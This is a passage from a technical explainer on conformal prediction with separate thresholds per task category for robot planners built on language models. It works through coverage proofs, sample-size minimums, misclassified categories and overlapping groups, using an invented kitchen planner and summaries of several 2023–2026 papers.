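*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) points out that the categories must not overlap. An engineer who cares about both hazards and long tasks would therefore have to split the tasks into four groups.

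A task's category may also depend on the correct action, which the planner doesn't know. In that case, the planner tests each option against the threshold for the category the task would belong to if that option were correct.

### Why coverage holds within each category

Suppose the new task is hazardous, and so are 20 of the 400 calibration tasks. If we list all 401 tasks and shuffle only the 21 hazardous ones among the places they occupy, the joint distribution of the list doesn't change, because the 401 tasks are exchangeable. The shuffle also doesn't change which places hold hazardous tasks. The 21 hazardous tasks are therefore exchangeable among themselves, conditional on which places they occupy. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this as a lemma.

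From here the proof is the same as for marginal coverage. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks. The planner keeps the correct action if the new score is among the 19 lowest, so coverage is 19/21, or 90.5 percent. The same argument gives coverage of k_g / (n_g + 1), which is at least 1 − α, for any category and number of examples.

Averaging over how many calibration tasks happen to fall in the category completes the proof.

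The proof does not hold if the calibration scores influence the categories. Suppose an engineer moves some routine tasks with very low confidence in the correct action to a category called "odd". Removing these hard examples raises the routine threshold, but new routine tasks will still include hard ones, so the planner will leave out the correct action more often than it should. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore require the engineer to choose the categories without using the calibration data, though the engineer may use data set aside for training.

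Coverage is still an average within each category. If four fifths of hazardous tasks involve the stove and one fifth involve the microwave, 95 percent coverage on stove tasks and 70 percent on microwave tasks would satisfy a 90 percent guarantee for hazardous tasks.

### Separate thresholds for the invented planner

Suppose again that the engineers know exactly how often the invented planner gives each level of confidence. Hazardous tasks had no effect on the single threshold, so the routine threshold stays at 0.40. The engineers have to lower the hazardous threshold to 0.10 to reach 90 percent coverage on hazardous tasks.

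| Outcome | Hazardous tasks, one threshold | Hazardous tasks, separate thresholds | All tasks, one threshold | All tasks, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, correctly | 28% | 20% | 82.15% | 81.75% |
| Asks, and the person picks the correct option | 7% | 70% | 7.95% | 11.10% |
| Acts alone, wrongly (silent error) | 65% | 10% | 9.90% | 7.15% |
| Coverage | 35% | 90% | 90.10% | 92.85% |

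In 10,000 tasks, silent errors on hazardous tasks fall from 325 to 50, and requests for help rise from 795 to 1,110. Of the 315 extra requests, 275 replace silent errors. The other 40 interrupt the person over hazardous tasks that the robot would have got right.

The engineers could reach the same coverage on hazardous tasks by lowering the threshold to 0.10 for every task. But the robot would then ask for help on 24 percent of routine tasks and 26.3 percent of all tasks, more than twice as often as with separate thresholds.

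One hazardous task in ten still ends in a silent error. The robot now acts alone on only 30 percent of hazardous tasks, so a third of its unassisted actions on them are wrong, down from 70 percent under the single threshold. Few people would accept that error rate from a robot working near a stove.

The engineers can choose a lower error level for hazardous tasks than for routine ones. Vovk recommends different levels where errors in one category do more harm than in another. For this planner, any coverage target above 90 percent for hazardous tasks lowers their threshold to 0.02, and the robot asks for help with every one of them. Because those tasks are rare, the overall help rate would rise only from 11.1 to 12.6 percent.

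### How many examples a category needs

Each category needs at least 9 calibration examples for a 90 percent target, 19 for 95 percent and 99 for 99 percent, the same minimums that apply to a single calibration set covering all tasks. With fewer, the planner keeps every option and asks for help on every task in that category.

If 5 percent of tasks are hazardous, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 hazardous ones. That is usually enough for a 90 percent target, but more than a third of such samples contain fewer than 19, which is too few for a 95 percent target. Collecting 99 hazardous examples by random sampling takes about 2,000 tasks.

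Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that a better rule for setting the threshold would not reduce these minimums. Suppose a rule sees eight hazardous examples and, with a 90 percent target, sets a threshold that excludes some options. Suppose also that the correct action in a ninth hazardous task has confidence below that threshold. If the nine tasks come in random order, the ninth has a one-in-nine chance of coming last, as the new task. When it does, the rule sees the same eight examples, sets the same threshold and misses the correct action. The chance of a miss is therefore at least 11.1 percent, which exceeds the permitted 10 percent.

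The theorem covers deterministic rules that use only the category's own examples and don't depend on their order, so it doesn't apply to methods that also use data from other categories.

When a task type has slightly more than the minimum number of calibration examples, the planner may be more cautious than the target requires. With 18 hazardous examples and a 90 percent target, the rank is 18, so the threshold is the lowest of the 18 confidences and coverage averages 94.7 percent. With 19 examples, the rank is still 18, so the threshold is the second-lowest confidence and average coverage falls to exactly 90 percent. Aldirawi and Guo show that rules of this kind cannot avoid such excess coverage unless they assume something about the scores.

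A bigger problem with small categories is that coverage depends more on which calibration examples happen to be drawn. It varies as before, but the relevant number of examples is now the number in the category. With 20 examples and a 90 percent target, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 19 and 2, if the draws are independent and no scores tie. It falls below 90 percent for 39 percent of calibration sets, and below about 78 percent for 5 percent of them.

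| Examples in the category | Average coverage | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets reach |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.0% | 71.7% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 78.4% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 84.8% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 86.4% |

The more categories there are, the more likely it is that at least one will have low coverage by chance. With seven task types and 20 examples of each, there is a 30 percent chance that coverage on at least one type falls below about 78 percent. Vovk advises keeping at least about 100 examples in a typical category.

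An engineer can also apply KnowNo's correction for unlucky calibration sets within a category. With 100 hazardous examples, using the 97th score instead of the 91st gives at least 90 percent coverage on hazardous tasks for 99 percent of calibration sets, and coverage averages 96 percent across sets. This guarantee requires at least 44 examples, so 20 are not enough.

A small sample would mostly make the invented planner's robot ask for help more often. The planner gives the correct option a confidence of 0.02 on one in ten hazardous tasks. A sample of 20 hazardous examples has a 61 percent chance of including at least two such tasks. If it does, the hazardous threshold is 0.02 and the robot asks for help on every hazardous task.

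### Collecting rare tasks on purpose

The proof assumes exchangeability only among tasks of the same category. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) states the guarantee under this weaker assumption. How often each category occurs in the calibration set does not matter, as long as the examples in each category resemble the tasks of that category the robot will meet.

Engineers can therefore collect hazardous tasks on purpose. A calibration set of 300 routine and 100 hazardous tasks gives both types a reasonable number of examples. A random sample would need about 2,000 tasks to include 100 hazardous ones. At the rate Ren and colleagues labelled single-step tasks for KnowNo, labelling 2,000 tasks would take seven and a half hours, while labelling 400 would take one and a half.

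If the engineers used the same 400 tasks to set a single threshold, the invented planner would ask for help too often. A quarter of those tasks are hazardous, so a threshold of 0.40 would cover only 78.5 percent of the sample, and the engineers would have to lower it to 0.10. In ordinary use, where 5 percent of tasks are hazardous, the robot would then ask for help on 26.3 percent of tasks.

The engineers still have to choose the 100 hazardous tasks carefully. If all of them involve a microwave, the threshold may be wrong for tasks that involve a deep fryer.

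### When the mix of tasks changes

For the same reason, the guarantee still holds when the mix of task types changes. In the household where 80 percent of tasks are hazardous, a single threshold of 0.40 gives the invented planner coverage of 0.80 × 35 + 0.20 × 93 = 46.6 percent. Separate thresholds give it 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 93 = 90.6 percent, and the robot doesn't need to be recalibrated for that home. The help rate does rise, from 11.1 percent in the original mix to 57.6 percent in this household.

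Separate thresholds do not protect against changes within a category, such as a new kind of cookware that the language model misjudges. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which each language model got its own threshold, based on its first-round answers. The models' behaviour then shifted towards conformity, and with a 90 percent target, coverage collapsed despite the separate thresholds. With a 95 percent target, separate thresholds helped much more, but coverage for the two most vulnerable models, Qwen and Mistral, still reached only about 90 and 88 percent.

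### Spam filtering

Several studies have compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for each category on the same data. With a single threshold, Vovk's spam filter made errors on 9.1 percent of spam and 3.6 percent of genuine email, when 5 percent was permitted. Vovk then computed one threshold from the spam in the calibration set and another from the genuine email, and the filter tested each label against its own threshold. Over eight random splits of the data, the error rates averaged 5.15 percent on spam and 5.10 percent on genuine email.

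The filter became only slightly less decisive, as the share of messages with both labels or neither in the prediction set rose from about 1.4 to 1.5 percent. Its classifier was wrong about 5 percent of the time anyway, so the filter could nearly always give a single label and still meet the target.

Error rates on spam still varied between individual splits, from 2.9 to 7.9 percent. Errors on genuine email became more common, because the single threshold had been giving email more coverage than the target required. Vovk notes that losing an email does much more harm than letting spam through, so an engineer building a spam filter would do better to set a lower error level for email than to aim for equal error rates.

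### Forecasts of AI-agent scores

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) forecasts the quality scores of 50 AI agents a day ahead. The scores combine benchmark results with measures of popularity, public sentiment and software upkeep. The paper uses conformal prediction to put an interval around each forecast, with a coverage target of 80 percent.

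Gao and colleagues classified 35 agents as stable and 15 as volatile, according to how much sentiment about an agent differed between online platforms. Using a separate threshold for each group, instead of one for all agents, raised average coverage for volatile agents from 64.6 to 80.4 percent and made their intervals 22 percent wider. Coverage for stable agents was 80 percent either way.

These figures conflict with another result in the paper, an average coverage of 80.4 percent across all 50 agents under the single threshold. If stable agents had 80 percent coverage and volatile ones 64.6 percent, the average would be about 75 percent. Separate calibration plausibly improves coverage for volatile agents, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

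### News and tweets in African languages

Vangala and Navya (2026) test the closest match to KnowNo's rule in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*. Their system uses the same score, labels a text only if the prediction set holds a single label, and passes the rest to a person. They trained one classifier to sort news in 16 African languages into seven topics, set a 90 percent target, and averaged the results over 30 random splits into calibration and test data.

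With one threshold for all languages, coverage was 90.2 percent overall but 77.5 percent for Somali and 96.4 percent for Nigerian Pidgin. With a separate threshold for each language, every language's coverage was between 89.1 and 91.0 percent.

| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, Somali | 77.5% | About 90% |
| Somali articles passed to a person | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| Automatic Somali labels that are correct | 79.5% | 94.4% |
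| All articles passed to a person | 6.6% | 10.1% |

As with the invented planner, requests for human help rise slightly overall and sharply in the category where the single threshold worked badly. Wrong automatic labels fell from about 19 percent of Somali articles to about 3 percent. This is well below the permitted 10 percent because, with seven topics, many of the sets that lack the correct label contain either several wrong labels or none, and those articles go to a person.

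Separate thresholds do not always increase the total amount of help. Vangala and Navya also classified the sentiment of tweets in 12 languages, a harder task for their model, and separate thresholds slightly reduced the share of tweets passed to a person, from 59.4 to 58.4 percent. Languages that had been getting more coverage than they needed could have higher thresholds, which offset the extra help in other languages.

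They also tested the tweet classifier on two languages missing from its training data, Oromo and Tigrinya. With the single threshold, it labelled 9.3 percent of Oromo tweets and 16.8 percent of Tigrinya tweets by itself. Only 34 and 38 percent of those labels were correct, about the same as guessing among three sentiments. Thresholds computed from a few hundred examples in each language restored 90 percent coverage by sending at least 95 percent of the tweets to a person. A planner that did no better than chance on some kind of hazard would likewise have to ask almost every time.

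The study also tested how many calibration examples each language needs. The standard deviation of coverage across random splits was 6 percentage points with 20 examples, about 3 with 100 and 2 with 200, close to the 6.3, 3.0 and 2.1 that the Beta distribution predicts. Small samples also made more work for people. The classifier passed 17.5 percent of the news articles to them with 20 examples per language, and 10.9 percent with all the available calibration data.

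These results come from random splits, which make calibration and test data exchangeable within each language. When Vangala and Navya instead used the official split of the tweets, coverage with separate thresholds fell to 79.8 percent for Moroccan Arabic and 84.8 percent for both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. The tweets within those languages must have differed between the calibration and test data, because each language had its own threshold and a change in the mix of languages could not have caused the drop.

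### Robots that touch things

*Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (Marques, Popov and Berenson, 2026) applies separate thresholds to a robot's physical movements. Its method, CaPTURe, predicts a region that should contain the robot, or the object it controls, one moment later. The tests, all in simulation, involved tilting a board to roll a marble through a maze and inserting a peg into a hole about one millimetre wider than the peg.

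The predictions are less accurate when the object moves freely than when a wall restricts it. The method therefore uses different thresholds for movements that end in free space and movements that end in contact. The outcome isn't known in advance, so the method builds a region for each possibility and combines them. The categories also depend on the current state and the robot's action. Marques and colleagues used 70 percent of the calibration data to choose the categories and the remaining 30 percent to compute the thresholds.

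The table compares this method with a single threshold and with a version whose categories depend on the state and action but not on the contact at the end of the movement. The target was 90 percent.

| Where the movement ends | One threshold | Separate thresholds, contact ignored | Separate thresholds, contact included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in free space | 76.4% | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| Marble against a wall | 96.4% | 93.1% | 90.2% |
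| Marble in a corner | 99.0% | 94.8% | 90.6% |
| Peg in free space | 83.1% | 84.9% | 91.0% |
| Peg touching at a point | 96.7% | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| Peg touching along an edge | 93.1% | 94.5% | 90.3% |

Overall coverage was close to 90 percent for all three methods. The single-threshold method uses a slightly different score, so it is fairer to compare the last two columns. They show that separate thresholds correct the gap only if the categories distinguish easier cases from harder ones.

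To collect calibration data, Marques and colleagues sampled starting positions from every kind of contact for the peg and used a regular grid of positions, speeds and tilts for the marble. They collected the test movements in much the same way, so the table does not show coverage on the movements the robot makes while carrying out a plan.

In a separate test of task completion, the robot inserted the peg from 78 percent of 50 starting positions with CaPTURe and from 48 percent with the single threshold. A variant of CaPTURe with a different score succeeded from only 20 percent, though it too had at least 90 percent coverage in every kind of contact in the table. The variant's regions were more irregular, which made them harder to plan with.

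### A robot that can refuse to act

In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) tested separate thresholds on a simulated robot arm that handles groceries. A trained predictor estimates whether a proposed movement will use too much force, and the robot executes the movement only if the estimate is below a threshold. They aimed for at most 5 percent of executed movements to be unsafe. There were ten tasks, one for each grocery item, with about 38 calibration examples per task.

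Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on many random splits of the data and counted how often each task stayed within the 5 percent limit. With one threshold for all tasks, the worst task, handling ketchup, met the limit in 71 percent of splits, compared with 93 percent for the worst task when each had its own threshold. Using separate thresholds reduced the share of movements the robot carried out from 80 to 74 percent and its task completion rate from 71 to 69 percent.

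The paper presents the 5 percent limit as a guarantee, but its calibration procedure limits unsafe movements as a share of all proposed movements, including those the robot refuses. If the robot refuses half of them, up to 10 percent of the movements it carries out could be unsafe. The evidence that the limit holds for movements the robot carries out therefore comes from the experiment.

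## How should the task types be chosen, and what if a task is put in the wrong one?

Singh and colleagues could set a separate threshold for each grocery item because their robot handled only ten. A household robot has no ready-made list of task types, so its engineers have to write one.

The task types have to be chosen before anyone looks at the calibration scores. Choosing groups from the calibration data takes a special method. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes one, AFCP, which picks for each new case the one personal attribute that most needs its own calibration, or none. AFCP repeats the calibration many times, leaving out one example each time, which takes a lot of computing and gives noisy results when groups are small.

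The robot also has to be able to tell which category a task belongs to before it acts. It can't do this for "tasks that end in a fire", but it can for "tasks with a metal object and a microwave" if it can recognise both objects.

Each category also needs enough examples, because with the bare minimum a single example can set the threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates an alarm for each surgical task on 19 successful runs, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) calibrates a similar alarm on 20 runs and reports that a single unusual run can raise the threshold so much that some methods miss many failures. For a planner, one unusually hard example would lower the threshold and make the robot ask more often.

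A task type can have good coverage under a shared threshold only because other types lowered that threshold, so the types that did well may need separate thresholds too. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, four language models shared a threshold, and Llama seemed to keep its coverage when the models began to conform. The other three had given the correct answer less than 0.1 percent confidence on 12 to 21 percent of questions, compared with 1.7 percent for Llama. These low scores had lowered the threshold for all four. With its own threshold, Llama lost coverage too.

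### Instructions, objects, length or difficulty

The simplest grouping is by instruction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this for a failure alarm, with one threshold for each task. This suits a robot with a fixed set of tasks. But in a home, people rarely repeat an instruction word for word, and the same instruction can be harmless or dangerous depending on the objects present. "Place the bowl in the microwave" is a routine order if every bowl on the counter is safe to heat, but it can be dangerous if one isn't.

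Grouping tasks by the objects present tracks the hazard more closely. *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a robot that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object such as a chair, bed or toilet. It computes one threshold from 500 simulated searches, with a target of 70 percent. The robot knows from the start what it is looking for, so each kind of object could have had its own threshold. The guarantee is meant to hold for 99 percent of calibration sets, which takes at least 13 searches per threshold at that target. An object that accounts for 5 percent of the 500 searches would have about 25.

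A kitchen robot has to spot the dangerous objects for itself. *CompCPZ* (Zhang, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) tested ready-made object detectors on simulated tabletop scenes. One detector missed 29 percent of objects in low-resolution images and 7 percent in sharper ones, while a detector trained on 800 images from the same simulator missed none. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models notice unsafe actions in the home, finds that they miss brief hazards when they see too few video frames per second, and that five frames per second works best.

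Grouping tasks by length would help with long tasks, which Wang and colleagues pool with short ones in CoFineLLM. But the robot would have to identify the group at the first step. Suppose it began every task with the threshold for short tasks and switched to the lower threshold for long tasks after the third step. If the hard step of a long task came second, the higher threshold could already have removed the correct action. The groups therefore can't be based on the number of steps the robot ends up taking, but they could be based on the number of errands named in the order.

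Engineers can also address the cause of low coverage directly by training a model to predict which tasks the planner will find hard. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) takes this approach to open-ended questions, for which a system samples several answers from a language model and keeps some of them. If the samples include a correct answer for only 40 percent of the questions of some kind, no threshold can reach 90 percent coverage on that kind. (KnowNo avoids this ceiling by always offering "an option not listed here".) The method predicts whether the samples will include a correct answer, and calibrates on the questions for which it predicts they will. Its coverage theorem subtracts a penalty for questions wrongly put in that category.

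A category of hard tasks can mix harmless and dangerous ones. If most of them are hard because the person didn't say which drawer to use, 90 percent coverage on the category guarantees little about coverage on the tasks that involve hot oil.

### Averages inside a hazardous type

Even in a category defined by hazard, coverage is an average over tasks involving stoves, microwaves, knives and other hazards. The bound for rare types also applies within the category, so at α = 0.10, a subtype that makes up a tenth of hazardous tasks can have zero coverage while the category as a whole has 90% coverage.

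With a threshold of 0.10 for hazardous tasks, the invented planner still excludes the correct option in the 10 percent of those tasks where it gives that option a confidence of 0.02. If these are exactly the tasks with metal in the microwave, the robot gets every one of them wrong without asking for help, even though coverage on hazardous tasks is 90 percent.

The engineers could split the category, but five subtypes would need at least 45 examples in total, and about 500 to follow Vovk's advice on category size. They could instead keep one category and lower its error level. At α = 0.01, any subtype that makes up at least a tenth of hazardous tasks has at least 90 percent coverage, including subtypes that nobody thought to separate. This requires at least 99 hazardous examples, and the invented planner would then ask for help with every hazardous task.

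### Hazardous tasks that the robot takes for routine

The guarantee belongs to the category that the robot assigns, whether or not the task belongs there. Suppose the robot takes a fifth of hazardous tasks for routine ones, regardless of the planner's confidence, and never makes the opposite mistake. Those tasks get the routine threshold of 0.40, which gives hazardous tasks 35 percent coverage. The others get the hazardous threshold of 0.10 and 90 percent coverage. Coverage on all hazardous tasks is then

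0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 35 = 79 percent.

Both guarantees still hold. Coverage is 90 percent on the tasks the robot labels hazardous and 92.4 percent on those it labels routine, because the misplaced tasks make up only about 1 percent of the routine group. An engineer who checked coverage by the robot's labels would miss the shortfall, which shows up only when people sort the test tasks.

In practice, the robot's mistakes about hazards are likely to coincide with overconfidence. If the language model misses the fact that a bowl is metal, the robot may label the task routine and be confident about heating the bowl. Suppose the fifth of hazardous tasks that are misplaced all come from the 65 percent in which the planner gives the wrong option a confidence of at least 0.90. The routine threshold then excludes the correct option in every misplaced task.

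| Hazardous tasks that the robot takes for routine | Coverage on hazardous tasks | Silent errors on hazardous tasks, per 10,000 tasks of all types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50 |
| A fifth, regardless of confidence | 79% | 105 |
| A fifth, all from those where the planner is confidently wrong | 73% | 135 |

In the last case, coverage on hazardous tasks is close to the lowest the guarantee allows. If the robot mislabels a share m of hazardous tasks and never labels a routine task hazardous, coverage on hazardous tasks is at least (1 − m)(1 − α), which is 72 percent here.

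Labelling a routine task hazardous does much less harm than labelling a hazardous task routine. If the robot recognised every hazardous task but also labelled a tenth of routine tasks hazardous, the thresholds would not change and coverage on hazardous tasks would stay at 90 percent. The help rate would rise from 11.1 to 12.6 percent. Engineers should therefore have the robot treat doubtful tasks as hazardous. False alarms do weaken the guarantee, however. In this example, about two thirds of the tasks labelled hazardous would be routine, so the guarantee alone would ensure only 71 percent coverage on the truly hazardous ones.

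The engineers also have to sort the calibration tasks with the robot's own classifier, even if they could sort them more accurately by hand. Otherwise, the hazardous examples would include tasks that the robot would treat as routine, and the examples in a category would no longer be exchangeable with the tasks that get that category's threshold.

*Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists unreliable group labels as a problem for future work. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) partly solves it by letting a task belong fractionally to a group, for example by counting as 70 percent hazardous. Coverage then holds for the true groups if the information used to set the fractions includes everything that affects the score. A robot that overlooks the metal bowl would fail this condition, because the oversight affects both the fraction and the score. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration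 via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies the accuracy of predicted probabilities instead of coverage. It shows how to limit the error on the true groups using only an imperfect classifier of group membership.

### Categories that depend on the correct action

Engineers may want 90 percent coverage on tasks in which the person wants something heated. The robot can't tell which tasks those are, so it tests each option against the threshold for that option's category, as Vovk's spam filter did. The robot then always tests the correct action against the right threshold, and the results for the other options don't affect coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) uses the same rule for language models that classify text.

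Suppose someone says "I'd like the soup", which could mean that the robot should heat it or just fetch it. The engineers have nine calibration tasks where the correct action was to heat something and nine where it was to fetch something. With a 90 percent target, each threshold is the lowest confidence in the correct action among its nine tasks, say 0.20 for heating and 0.35 for fetching.

| Confidence in "heat" | Confidence in "fetch" | Options kept | What the robot does |
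|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Heat | Heats the soup |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | Both | Asks |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Both | Asks |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | Fetch | Fetches the soup |

If the soup is in a metal tin, the dangerous mistake is to heat it when the person only wanted it fetched. The robot can make this mistake without asking for help only if the prediction set leaves out "fetch". The threshold for fetching therefore limits the mistake to at most 10 percent of tasks in which fetching is correct. To reduce this limit to 5 percent, the engineers have to lower the error level for fetching, which takes at least 19 fetching examples. These are easy to collect because fetching is common and safe. Lowering the threshold for heating would not help, since it would only keep "heat" in the set more often.

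Multi-step tasks are harder to handle this way. If the category is "the correct plan includes heating", the robot can't determine at the first step whether an option will lead to a plan that includes heating, so it has to keep every option that meets the lower of the two thresholds.

### Steering a robot only where it does no harm

The rewriting method in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* uses a category for cases in which rewriting the robot's instructions does harm, which nobody can observe in advance. The robot runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and small changes in wording can decide whether the robot succeeds. In a process called steering, a second model watches the scene and keeps replacing the person's order with short instructions such as "put the green block in the blue bin".

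Before each task, a predictor looks at the first camera images and the order, and estimates how much steering would change the success rate. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the robot with and without steering in situations held out from training, such as scenes with new objects or orders with new wording. They kept only the m cases in which steering had lowered the success rate, sorted their predicted improvements from low to high, and took number ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The system steers only if the predicted improvement reaches it. By the usual ranking argument,

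P(the system steers, given that steering would do harm) ≤ α.

The researchers used α = 0.10 and compared the result with an uncalibrated system that steers whenever the predicted improvement is at least zero. They ran 10,000 simulated episodes and also tested a real robot arm.

| | Simulation, uncalibrated | Simulation, calibrated | Real arm, uncalibrated | Real arm, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
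| Share of harmful cases in which the system steers | 38.9% | 9.3% | 61.1% | 2.2% |
| Share of other cases in which it steers | 70.2% | 67.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Share of steered cases that are harmful | 29.9% | 9.6% | 16.9% | 0.7% |

In simulation, the robot succeeded in 70.9 percent of episodes when the system always steered, 75.0 percent with the uncalibrated rule and 76.0 percent with the calibrated one.

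The guarantee applies only to the first row. The third row follows from the paper's other figures, which imply that steering would have done harm in 43.5 percent of the simulated episodes and 25 percent of those on the real arm. If h is the share of cases in which steering would do harm, f the rate of steering in those cases and t the rate in all others, then

share of steered cases that are harmful = hf / (hf + (1 − h)t).

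In simulation, the first and third rows are nearly equal after calibration, but only because h was close to a half. If steering would do harm in 90 percent of cases and the system steered at the same rates as before, 55 percent of its steering would be harmful. The guarantee would still hold, because the system would steer in only 9.3 percent of the cases where steering would do harm.

The guarantee does limit harmful steering to a share αh of all tasks, though, and αh can't exceed α. In the calibrated simulation, harmful steering happened in about 4 percent of episodes.

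The 10 percent is also an average over all kinds of harmful cases. For the real arm, the paper gives one example of a task where calibration reduced harmful steering, which was placing a bowl on top of a microwave and closing the microwave door. The arm was tested on four tasks in three versions each. A quarter of those twelve combinations is three, so the 2.2 percent probably comes from very few distinct situations.

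Whether steering harms a case is estimated from trials. If steering made no difference to a task with a 50 percent success rate, 20 attempts with it and 20 without would still make it look harmful 44 percent of the time. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) points out that the standard guarantee for each category of answer requires the recorded labels to be correct. With noisy labels, the 10 percent limit applies to the cases that look harmful in such trials, which may not be the cases that steering actually harms.

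### CompCPZ and the parts of an instruction

CompCPZ calibrates each kind of spatial relation separately, rather than each whole task or instruction. The four kinds are near, inside, between and avoid. CompCPZ splits an instruction such as "go near the red mug or the blue plate, but avoid the rug" into these relations, so the robot can follow many different instructions with only four calibration sets.

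For each relation, the system draws an inner region, meant to lie within the area that satisfies the relation, and an outer region, meant to contain that area. The nonconformity score of a calibration example is the smallest safety margin for which both conditions hold. Zhang and colleagues sort the scores for each kind of relation and use the score at the usual rank as the margin. The system then combines the regions, taking their overlap for "and", their union for "or" and everything outside for "not".

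The error levels add up, so if each relation has a 10 percent chance of a wrong region, an instruction with four relations is only guaranteed to come out right at least 60 percent of the time. To guarantee 90 percent, each relation needs an error level of 2.5 percent, which takes at least 39 examples of each kind of relation. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that keeping actual coverage within 5 percentage points of the target, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 740 examples for one kind of relation, or about 1,015 of each kind for all four at once. In simulations with four types of error in the objects' positions, coverage stayed within 1 percentage point of the target.

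A wrong category would do more damage here than in the kitchen example. If the system read "avoid" as "near", it would send the robot to the place it was told to stay away from, and no margin would prevent that. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o break down 49 instructions, it reproduced the expected structure exactly in 33 cases and gave a logically equivalent one in the other 16. Those instructions used a small, fixed set of phrases, so ordinary speech may cause more errors.

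Finding the objects was a bigger problem in their tests. The simulated robot ended up in a correct region in two of ten trials with a ready-made detector that was typically off by 16 centimetres, and in all 50 trials with a detector trained on the simulator's own images.

### Hazards nobody listed

Suppose the engineers list heat, blades and electricity as hazards, and someone asks the robot to pour bleach into a bucket containing vinegar. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, but the order matches none of the listed hazards, so the robot treats it as routine. If such orders make up less than a tenth of routine tasks, the robot can get every one of them wrong and still meet the 90 percent guarantee. A longer list would help with the hazards added to it, but some would always be left out.

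Calibration on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones either. *SAFE* (2025), a failure alarm for robots, sets its thresholds on familiar tasks and then monitors new ones. The paper warns that the two sets of tasks may come from different distributions, so the false-alarm rate can differ from the chosen rate.

Fixed safety rules have the same gap. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) let a learned model rank a robot's possible movements, but block any movement that breaks rules based on the robot's shape, joints and stopping distance. They prove that the learned model can never override the rules, and state that this guarantee does not cover hazards outside the model the rules are based on.

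The engineers could add a category for unfamiliar tasks and have the robot always ask for help with them. This category would need no calibration data. But the robot would have to recognise unfamiliar tasks, and an order to mix two household liquids in a bucket may look ordinary.

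## Can coverage be guaranteed for many overlapping types at once?

If a robot is told to fry an egg while a toddler plays in the kitchen, its task is both "near a child" and "uses heat". Separate thresholds require categories that don't overlap, so engineers would need four: near a child only, uses heat only, both, and neither. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of categories. Ten features give 1,024 categories, and a 90 percent target would then require at least 9,216 calibration tasks, nine for each category, or far more if some categories are rare.

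The engineers may not need 90 percent coverage in every combination. They could ask for 90 percent on all tasks near a child and 90 percent on all tasks that use heat. The frying task would then count as an example of both types.

### The most cautious threshold

One way to do this is to compute a threshold for each type from all its examples, and another from all tasks together. A new task gets the lowest threshold among the types it belongs to. Barber and colleagues prove that a version of this rule, with a slightly stricter rank, gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every listed group above a chosen size. For example, a task near a child never gets a threshold higher than the one for that type, so belonging to other types cannot lower its coverage.

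This makes the planner more cautious than the target requires, and the list of groups can't be too rich. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of tasks that the groups can split in every possible way. If d numbers describe each task and the groups are all the sets of tasks within any given distance of any central point, the VC dimension is d + 1.

For predictions of a number, they show that a list with a VC dimension of at least 2n + 2 can require prediction sets as large as those needed to cover every large group. With 400 calibration tasks, representing each task with 801 numbers is enough to reach that dimension, and language models often represent a text with more. They also prove that the rule works nearly as well as if the right threshold for each group were known, but only when the VC dimension is far below δn/(log n)², where δ is the smallest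 group's share. For 400 tasks and a share of 5 percent, this bound is about 0.6, so the result offers little reassurance at KnowNo's sample size.

### Balancing the misses

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès avoid much of the extra caution in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*. They start by restating what coverage for every task means. Let f be a weighting, which attaches a number f(X) to each task X. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at every task if and only if, for every weighting f,

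E[f(X) × (covered − (1 − α))] = 0,

where "covered" is 1 if the prediction set contains the correct action and 0 if it doesn't. With α = 0.10, each covered task contributes +0.10 times its weight and each miss −0.90 times its weight. The two have to balance.

Weighting every task by 1 gives marginal coverage, while weighting tasks near a child by 1 and all others by 0 gives coverage on tasks near a child. By Vovk's theorem, no useful method can achieve balance under every weighting, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for weightings formed by scaling and adding those in a finite list.

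With one threshold, the invented planner covered 93 percent of routine tasks and 35 percent of hazardous ones. Under equal weights, the balance is nearly zero (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 55 = 0.1 percentage points). When the weighting counts only hazardous tasks, the balance is −2.75 points.

A weighting can also describe a change in the mix of tasks. If a household's ratio of tasks that use heat to other tasks is three times the average household's, the weight is 3 for tasks that use heat and 1 for the rest. The coverage guarantee extends to that household if the family of weightings includes this one and people there want the same things in the same tasks as people in the average household.

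### Fitting a threshold to each task

The method gives each task its own cutoff score, made of a baseline and an adjustment for each type the task belongs to:

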